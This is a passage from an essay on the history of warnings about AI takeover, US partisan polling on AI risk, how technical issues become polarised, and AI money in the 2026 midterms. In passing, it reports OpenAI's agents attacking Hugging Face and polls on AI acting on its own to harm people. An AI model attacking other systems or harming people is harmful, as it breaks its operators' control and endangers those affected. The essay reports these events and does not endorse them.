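But an old idea can be wrong, as astrology is. A critic can also argue that the concern's age counts against it, because a fear older than computers can't have begun as a response to evidence about them. Burck opened his article this way, with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, and Wiener himself used the apprentice story. Perhaps people have always told stories about creations that turn on their makers, and AI is the latest subject of those stories.

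This is partly right, and it may explain why the idea spreads so easily, but it explains less about why Wiener or Omohundro believed it. Wiener used fairy tales because the magic in them grants wishes exactly as worded, but his bottle factory example goes wrong in the same way without any magic. He also cited a real checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer. Readers who reject the fairy tales still have to address these other two examples.

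Having nine authors also makes the case look stronger than it is, because they read each other and did not all notice the danger independently. Turing and Wiener both cite Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quotes Good. The later authors did add steps to the argument that the earlier ones lacked, and a reader can check each step regardless of who thought of it first.

The most damaging objection is that 160 years of warnings without a catastrophe look like 160 years of false alarm. People who hold the concern reply that most of the early authors set no near date. That is only partly true:

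| Author | Year | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | "In the course of ages" |
| Turing | 1951 | Within a thousand years, if ever |
| Wiener | 1960 | None |
| Good | 1965 | Superhuman machine more likely than not by 2000 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Joy | 2000 | Powerful enough computers by about 2030 |
| Omohundro | 2008 | None |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | None |
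| Bostrom | 2014 | None of his own |

Good's date is the only one in the table that has passed, and he was wrong. He was recommending the machine when he set the date, so his mistake was more a failed promise than a failed warning. Enthusiasts made similar mistakes. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1964 Burck found that he still stood by the prediction. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Wiener would not predict even when a machine would play chess at master level. His friends estimated 10 to 25 years, and it took 23.

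How much the lack of a machine takeover so far should reassure people depends on when they expected one. Suppose somebody in 1951 thought there was a 50% chance that machines would ever take control, and spread that chance evenly over Turing's thousand years. By 2026 only 75 of those years had passed, so the lack of a takeover should have lowered the estimate to about 48%. Somebody who had spread the same 50% over the years up to 2000 should have given up the prediction once 2000 ended.

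A warning with no date can't fail, which protects the early authors from the charge of false alarm but also means their warnings earn no credit for having survived. Wiener does get credit for the claims people could check, such as his claim that a machine which learns will do things its makers did not foresee. Vinge took a bigger risk by saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could still be right if it arrives in the next four years or so.

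## Whether the public divides by party over AI risk

Donald Trump suggested in September 2026 that Democrats had talked the public into fearing AI. If that were true, we would expect Democratic voters to fear AI and most Republican voters not to. Pollsters have asked both groups about AI since at least 2021, and the size of the gap between them, and sometimes its direction, depends on the question.

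The table below uses polls from several kinds of organisation. Those from research institutes and universities are Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and AP-NORC (2026), and the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025). AP-NORC is a joint project of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. News organisations commissioned others. The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll by NBC News, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covered one by Politico and the research firm Public First. The campaign group Demand Progress sponsored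 the poll in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results, does not list a sponsor.

The gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one, and a dash marks a missing figure. Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote, while the others sorted them by party.

| Poll and date | Sample | Answer | All | Rep. | Dem. | Gap |
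|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | "More concerned than excited" about AI's increased use in daily life | 50 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 42 | 38 | 45 | +7 |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, Feb.–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | AI's costs outweigh its benefits | 57 | – | – | – |
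| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, Oct. 2026 | Americans | AI is bad for society | 57 | 47 | 63 | +16 |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64 | 54 | 76 | +22 |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Americans | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 56 | 53 | 60 | +7 |
| Politico, in The Blaze, Sept. 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | 37 | 34 | 43 | +9 |
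| Reuters/Ipsos, Oct. 2026 | Voters | AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62 | – | – | – |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, Oct. 2026 | Americans | "High risk" of human extinction | 33 | 24 | 40 | +16 |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Americans | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58 | 54 | 66 | +12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65 | 53 | 77 | +24 |
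| Politico, in The Blaze, Sept. 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development | 48 | 44 | 58 | +14 |
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 44 | 54 | 36 | −18 |
| Demand Progress, in Common Dreams, Dec. 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Trust companies to "adequately prioritize safety" | – | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19 | 40 | 4 | −36 |

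### Concern and extinction

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. That year 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was higher. By 2023, the year AI researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the figures were 46% of Democrats and about 59% of Republicans. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern kept rising, until the two were level in June 2025. The higher Republican figures in 2021 and 2023 are evidence against the view that Democrats started the alarm, although Pew's question covers every worry about AI, from lost jobs to lost privacy.

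Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI causing human extinction, but the size of the gap depends on which levels of risk are counted. In a Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, as did 17% of those who voted for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent. Including people who saw a "significant" risk produces a 9-point gap, and adding those who saw a "moderate" risk widens it to 11 points (61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters). The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported that both sides had the same fear, but the two groups matched only at the highest level of risk.

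A very low threshold for concern can also hide a gap between the parties. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as a risk to society, counting everyone who called it at least "somewhat" risky. Nearly everyone met that threshold, so the parties could hardly differ on this measure, which counts a slightly uneasy Republican the same as a terrified Democrat.

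Wording changes the totals just as much, because people can believe that something could happen without thinking it likely. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters agreed that AI *could* get out of control and endanger humankind. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which only 27% thought extinction was *likely*.

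The ABC poll found the widest party gap on extinction, 16 points, but even in that poll one in four Republicans saw a high risk and most Democrats did not. People also did not divide by party immediately after Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS found that views on AI did not closely follow age or partisanship.

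### How much of a gap could be chance

Pollsters question a sample, so some of any gap may be luck. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. If it drew 100 such samples, about 95 should land within that distance of the answer it would get by asking everybody. A gap combines two separate errors, and its margin is the square root of the sum of their squares:

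√(4.7² + 4.3²) = √40.6 ≈ 6.4 points

TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor* gives AP-NORC's exact party figures for the share who think AI is developing too fast, 54% and 76%. The 22-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, and the true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points.

The UMass gap of 7 points could be due to sampling error. Eichen and colleagues do not say in their article how many people from each party answered, so this estimate uses the sample sizes from a similar poll. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, including 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. The margin of error for a group of *n* people is at most about 98/√*n* points, or 5.3 points for the Republicans and 5.2 for the Democrats. Combining these gives a margin of 7.4 points for the gap between the parties, which is larger than the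 gap UMass found.

It is also too optimistic, because pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the country, and this weighting usually reduces precision. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) accounts for that loss. In its poll of 1,165 people, the margins of error were 6.0 points for Republicans and 5.4 for Democrats, which makes the margin 8.1 points for the gap between them. If the UMass poll was about that precise, the true gap could be anything from 1 point in the Republicans' direction to 15 in the Democrats'.

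The UMass poll alone can't show that the parties differ about the threat to humanity. The later Politico and ABC polls strengthen the case because they also found Democrats more worried, and the gap in ABC's poll is about twice the margin of error expected for a poll of a thousand people.

### Regulation

More than half of Republicans want stricter rules on AI, as do larger majorities of Democrats. Commentators tend to report the Republican support and overlook that Democratic support is higher. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that the partisan gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", but further down it gives Annenberg's figures of 53% for Republicans and 77% for Democrats, a gap of 24 points.

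Eichen and colleagues expected the parties to divide over strict regulation but concluded that they were "of one mind". They found that party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. However, most American conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The result suggests that a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican think alike about AI rules, but there is still a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans overall.

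Republicans and Democrats differ less when asked about aims. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats would put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on international agreements, so this disagreement may be a bigger obstacle to it than any disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

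The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a similar pattern in the AP-NORC results. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. A Republican who worries about control may therefore still oppose a slowdown because of competition with China.

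### Trust in companies and politicians

The partisan gaps are widest when a pollster names a politician. In *Trump and AI*, Republicans and Democrats were 7 points apart on safety, but 36 points apart on whether they approved of Trump's AI policy and 68 points apart on whether they disapproved (18% of Republicans, 86% of Democrats). Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled AI better than Trump, and ScienceBlog reports a 65-point partisan gap on that question. That was the smallest gap for any policy area in the survey, compared with 75 points on immigration.

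Republicans haven't simply adopted the president's view. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. The pollsters interviewed people on 15 and 16 September, immediately after his "hoax" posts.

Answers to Pew's question about trusting the United States to regulate AI partly reflect who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to do it well. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. People who distrust the regulator can still strongly favor strict regulation.

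Few people in either party trust AI companies on safety, but Republicans trust them somewhat more. The gap has grown for some companies and not others. Axios (2026) reports that in an annual survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, despite its quarrel with the Trump administration over military uses of its AI. If Republicans saw warnings about AI risk as a Democratic cause, they would probably think much less of Anthropic, the company most closely associated with those warnings.

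Neither party has persuaded voters that it would handle AI better:

| Poll | Republicans better | Democrats better |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, Feb.–March 2026 | 20 | 19 |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 46 | 51 |
| New York Times/Siena, Sept. 2026 | 42 | 40 |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | 21 | 23 |

The NBC and AP-NORC figures are low because many people said neither party was better or they saw no difference. In Fox News's April poll, 97% picked a party, probably because the poll gave them little chance to do otherwise. The New York Times/Siena result pleased Republicans because Democrats led on every other issue in that poll, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). But the Republicans' 2-point lead is well within the margin of error, and Rothschild rightly called it small in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

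### Why these polls don't make a trend

Pew's 1-point gap from June 2025 and AP-NORC's 22-point gap from September 2026 can't show whether the parties moved apart, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who is equally excited and concerned about AI doesn't count as "more concerned" in Pew's poll but may well tell AP-NORC that development is too fast.

The partisan gap in the Annenberg survey depended on the question. Respondents were 7 points apart by party on whether AI would have a negative impact and 24 points apart on whether government had done too little.

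Comparing polls can mislead even when their questions sound the same. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 60% of registered voters said AI was moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The lower figure in September does not necessarily mean that alarm fell over the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fox asked voters about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its *development*, and each pollster finds and weights its respondents differently.

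Establishing a trend requires asking the same question again of a similar sample. Pew's series does this, and so does the Fox News poll of December 2025, in which 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Among Democrats, the rise was 10 points. The survey in Axios, which repeats its reputation scores each year, also shows Democrats coming to view the industry less favourably than Republicans do. These series all suggest that Democrats have become more worried relative to Republicans. None of them includes a question specifically about extinction, so it is unknown whether the partisan gap on that risk has widened.

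### How much voters care

Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote or attention, as distinct from what they think about it. It can be surprisingly low even for extinction. In the survey that Jain described, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI.

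After the midterms, commentators quoted two figures that seem to contradict each other. One is the 56% from the NBC exit poll, which Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". The other is from the New York Times/Siena survey, in which AI and data centres ranked only 19th among issues, according to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official cited by James Poulos in a column for The Blaze (2026). Infobae reports that fewer than 1% of voters in that survey named them as the most important issue.

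Both results can be right because the polls asked different questions. NBC named data centres and asked how big a factor they were, so a voter could say "major" while caring more about something else. Siena asked for the single issue that mattered most. A voter who worries most about grocery prices but also hates the data centre planned near her home would be in NBC's 56% but not in Siena's 1%. CBS News's own exit poll fits this reading, since the network reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

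Pew Research Center's pre-election survey, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), found that voters divide by party over the importance of AI, but much less than over the environment and climate policy. Pew asked registered voters about 16 issues separately, and 44% said AI was very important to their vote. That ranked it 11th, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. Among people backing Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. On the environment and climate policy, the figures were 66% and 15%.

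None of this measures how much voters care about extinction. The Siena pollsters did not ask about AI safety, but did ask opponents of data centres for their reasons. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% of those giving reasons mentioned water or the environment, and 18% mentioned a general distrust or dislike of AI. Infobae reports that Democrats gave environmental reasons almost twice as often as Republicans, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. One opponent cited the film *The Terminator*. Many Democrats may therefore oppose data centres for environmental reasons, while some Republicans may oppose them for reasons closer to a fear of AI itself.

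### Polls by campaigners, and leading questions

Groups that want AI regulated also pay for polls and choose the questions. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which favours safety mandates, polled 1,228 people for a newsletter. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported mandatory safety measures plus a government board that would approve advanced models before release. Support was 74% in each party. Another 7% preferred the alternative, "no regulation", under which any rules would apply to users and not developers, and 20% were unsure.

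Hardly anyone supports having no regulation, so almost any set of rules would have won. A person who wanted companies to publish their test results, but didn't want an approval board, could only choose the first option or "unsure". The result was less clear-cut when the same poll asked about an actual institution. In that question, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said Congress should authorise the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

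Pollsters can also influence answers by briefing people first, because a briefing can shift opinions, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that AI may add trillions of dollars to the world economy, then that there are widespread concerns about it, including among people who develop it. This is a sensible way to find out what people would think if they knew more about AI, but it doesn't measure what they think now.

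Polls from other sources support the campaigners' claim that most Americans want caution, but not the claim that the two parties want regulation equally. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development, even though the question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China. On support for regulation, Annenberg found a gap of 24 points between the parties and UMass found one of 12.

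### Other countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it is about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Support was strong in every country. It varied with how risky people thought AI was, but did not differ significantly between those who placed themselves on the left and those who placed themselves on the right. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented policies. They picked policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, although in China the difference was too small to be sure of.

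Ideology can still matter for other questions about AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, found strong support in Germany and the United States for making AI systems accurate and safe. But ideology influenced American answers more than German ones on whether AI should portray the world as it ought to be.

Lundgren and Tallberg's result is good evidence against the idea that the left naturally favours AI rules and the right naturally opposes them. It is weaker evidence about American parties, because only about one respondent in seven was American and a left-right scale doesn't record which party someone supports. A divide caused by loyalty to Trump or dislike of him could be large in one country and barely show up in a seven-country average.

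## How a scientific warning becomes a party question

American Democrats want stricter rules for AI than Republicans do, but majorities in both parties want some. In the 1990s the parties' voters were at least as close on climate change, but within about ten years they had moved far apart. Political scientists have several explanations of how a technical question becomes polarised by party, and each suggests something to look for with AI.

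### Leaders, elections and values

Few voters have time to study AI or the atmosphere, so they rely on people they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller modeled how people respond to elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures about what their supporters should think. In his model, how closely people follow politics affects whether they receive a cue. Those who receive it accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values, often because it comes from the other side. When a pollster calls, they answer with whatever comes to mind first.

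The model predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view, and that when leaders disagree, those same people are the furthest apart. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964 most leaders supported the war, and so did attentive liberals and conservatives. By 1970 prominent liberals had turned against it and attentive liberals had followed them, while people who paid little attention had moved much less.

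Edward Carmines and James Stimson explained a slower kind of change in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics. About four in five Republicans in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, compared with fewer than two in three Democrats. But Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president that year, voted against it, and liberal northern Democrats had been entering the Senate in larger numbers since the 1958 midterms. Politicians changed first, partly because elections brought in new ones. Voters then noticed that the parties differed, and over the following decades their views and loyalties shifted to match. Carmines and Stimson stress that most issues never reshape the parties and the electorate in this way.

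Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, puts more weight on values. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to judge a danger in the way that fits their group's outlook. One person's opinion on global warming has no effect on the climate, but he may lose friends over it. People Kahan calls "hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike interference with business, tend to doubt environmental dangers, while "egalitarian communitarians", who distrust inequality and commerce, tend to believe in them.

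In 2009 Kahan and four colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. They questioned about 1,850 Americans, more than 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about it. They gave some of them, chosen at random, a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, then asked everyone whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Among people who had not read the account, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave similar answers. Among those who had, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists expected the benefits to be greater, compared with only 23% of egalitarian communitarians. Balanced information was enough to divide people, without any mention of a party or politician.

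Still, nanotechnology never became a party question in the United States, so a potential division of this kind does not always develop. Kahan later compared two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American doctors began giving infants the hepatitis B vaccine in the 1990s with little public dispute. When the human papillomavirus vaccine arrived in 2006, its maker campaigned for states to require it for schoolgirls, and many parents first heard of it through a political fight. Because the two vaccines were so alike, Kahan blamed the different reactions on how people learned about them.

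### Climate change

Climate change did not begin as a Democratic cause. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and that summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or seriously harmed the American economy.

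Gallup has asked Americans for decades whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In the late 1990s about half of each party said yes. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said yes, compared with about four in ten Republicans, and by 2021 the figures were roughly 80% and 30%. In Gallup's data for 2001 to 2010, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found the pattern that Zaller's theory predicts. Democrats with more education were more likely to believe in global warming, but Republicans with more education were not.

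One explanation for the split is an organised effort to spread doubt. Dunlap and two colleagues examined 141 books published up to 2005 that denied or played down environmental problems, and linked more than 92% of them to conservative think tanks. Fossil fuel companies also paid for campaigns against limits on emissions. This explains where Republican politicians and broadcasters got their arguments, but it explains the timing less well, since the campaigns began around 1989 and the parties' voters still held similar views eight years later.

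The timing fits party cues better. In the autumn of 1997 President Clinton, a Democrat, promoted the Kyoto treaty on emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after his campaign and found that average opinion hardly changed, because strong Democrats had moved towards his view and strong Republicans away from it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican ones. They concluded that Republican voters had reacted against Democratic politicians at least as much as they had followed their own. If they are right, Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, helped turn Republicans against climate action by leading the campaign for it.

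A third explanation is that people may deny a problem because they dislike what others propose to do about it. In a small experiment published in 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told some Republicans that the answer to global warming was regulation and others that it was the free market. In the first group, 22% accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures, compared with 55% in the second.

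These explanations are mostly compatible. Companies had a reason to fund doubt about the warning because the remedy threatened their industry, and Republicans had a reason to listen because a Democratic president was promoting that remedy. Elections then had the effect Carmines and Stimson describe. Other Republicans noticed when Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had called for a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin.

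### AI before it was a campaign issue

AI had a promising start by this standard, as growing attention brought the parties closer together. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed just over 500 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, and just over 500 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between them halved from 32 points to 16.

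The officials disagreed more about policies than about what they expected AI to do. That might worry people who see a parallel with climate change, because in Campbell and Kay's experiment, disliking the remedy led people to disbelieve in the problem. But the survey did not cover extinction, and it took place before the parties had given clear cues about AI.

The party cue on AI came in October 2023, when President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order also covered discrimination and workers' rights. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called dangerous and said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

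By then the phrase "AI safety" had picked up a second meaning, and a Republican voter who heard it in 2024 could easily have thought it meant censorship. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how companies adjusted their products to reduce bias, sometimes clumsily, so that an image generator might show America's founders as black. Conservatives took this as proof that the products were "woke", and Elon Musk argued that a safe AI was one that told the truth even when the truth was politically incorrect.

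The fight over California's SB 1047 that year did not follow party lines. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to plan against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. Musk supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it, and the Democratic governor vetoed it.

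In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove that part, on a motion from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Senators had different reasons for removing it, so the margin overstates how much they agreed. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted against it once it was clearly going to fail. Others were defending their states' powers, or laws to protect children and musicians, and could do so without agreeing about the risk of extinction from AI. The Senate's 95–0 climate vote of 1997 is another reason not to rely on such totals.

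Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them (Sanders and Schneier, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026). Even so, Sanders and Schneier complained in March that few leaders of either party had taken a strong stand on AI.

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were unlikely allies in this period. Both opposed the moratorium on state laws and say that a handful of billionaires should not decide what happens to everyone else. They agree more on whom they oppose than on what they want. Sanders wants a halt to new data centres and protection for workers, while Bannon is a nationalist who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Still, their agreement shows that a Trump supporter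 could hear the warning from somebody on his own side.

### The rival super PACs

The attempt to block state laws also brought money into the argument. The Israeli news site Ynet, in *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), traces the counter-campaign to that attempt. In August 2025 investors and executives set up a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates) called Leading the Future. Its largest donors were Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI with his wife Anna. They wanted light federal rules that would override state ones. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics.

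Public First, founded a few months later, supports stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with the Republican Chris Stewart, and it has separate committees for candidates of each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. A third group of funders, which Gage calls AI Populists, includes teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Their committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates close to the industry.

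The networks' biggest battle was within one party, in a June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reports that groups favouring regulation spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed and who promised to take no instructions from either. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman then dropped a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested.

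Reports of what the AI groups spent on the election range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes the crypto industry's spending. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* gives the amount Leading the Future had raised, much of which it never spent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers only the primaries.

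| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, $170 million of it crypto | White |
| $125 million | Money raised by Leading the Future | GZERO Media |
| $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future plus $63 million by Public First (its own figure) | NDTV Profit |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against federal candidates, to 6 November | Gage |
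| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $27 million | The Bores primary, including allied groups | Fortune |

Taking crypto out of White's total leaves about $80 million, close to Gage's. The $117 million probably includes items that do not count as spending on federal candidates, such as advertisements by non-profit groups and the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. The best figure for spending to influence congressional elections is about $72 million. Supporters of regulation outspent their opponents, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

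They had less money if one counts everything technology billionaires gave. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, NDTV Profit reports. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Few people would call all of that AI money, but it helped Democrats present the industry as a Republican interest.

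Leading the Future had already spent $23.5 million by late June (WYSU, 2026), so it spent fairly little on federal races after the Bores contest. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The network could claim that 41 of its 48 candidates won, but most of them had safe seats. It entered three competitive races in November and lost all three.

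### The accord and the campaign

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It was a confusing cue for loyal Republicans, who could conclude either that AI was dangerous enough to need an auditor or that the companies were managing the danger and Congress should not intervene.

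Trump's hostility in September was as much a change of direction as a settled party line. By March he was accepting some rules on the points that worried the public most, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. An account Encode published after the Bores primary describes a White House that had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models.

Meanwhile, most of the campaign was about data centres rather than AI risk. Ynet reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found such advertisements in more than 130 races for Congress or governor. Data centres were an attractive target because voters could see them. A conservative writer at Hot Air reports in *The Two Trillion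 Dollar Question* (2026) seeing more yard signs in central Texas against data centres than for candidates.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that the local campaigns against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and the environment. They judged it unclear how far AI had affected the elections to Congress, even though they had reason to claim the result as a victory for their own cause. Both work for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

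Curi (2026) observed on election day, in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, that the television and online advertisements of Public First and Leading the Future "largely avoided" AI, even though both groups exist because of it. According to Ynet, campaigners for regulation succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concern about jobs, children and data centres.

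A few candidates raised the larger danger. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, although he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Nobody has published a count of advertisements that mentioned extinction, but it appears to have been a small part of the campaign, well behind data centres and jobs. The Democrats' victory is therefore poor evidence that voters chose a party because of the four-step argument for existential risk.

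It may not even show that opposing data centres wins votes. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) repeats a claim that Democratic candidates for governor who supported bans on data centres did worse than those who didn't. The candidates ran in different states against different opponents, so this comparison is weak too. High petrol prices, a crisis in the Persian Gulf and weariness with Trump were enough to produce a large Democratic victory without AI as an issue.

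### Is AI following climate's path?

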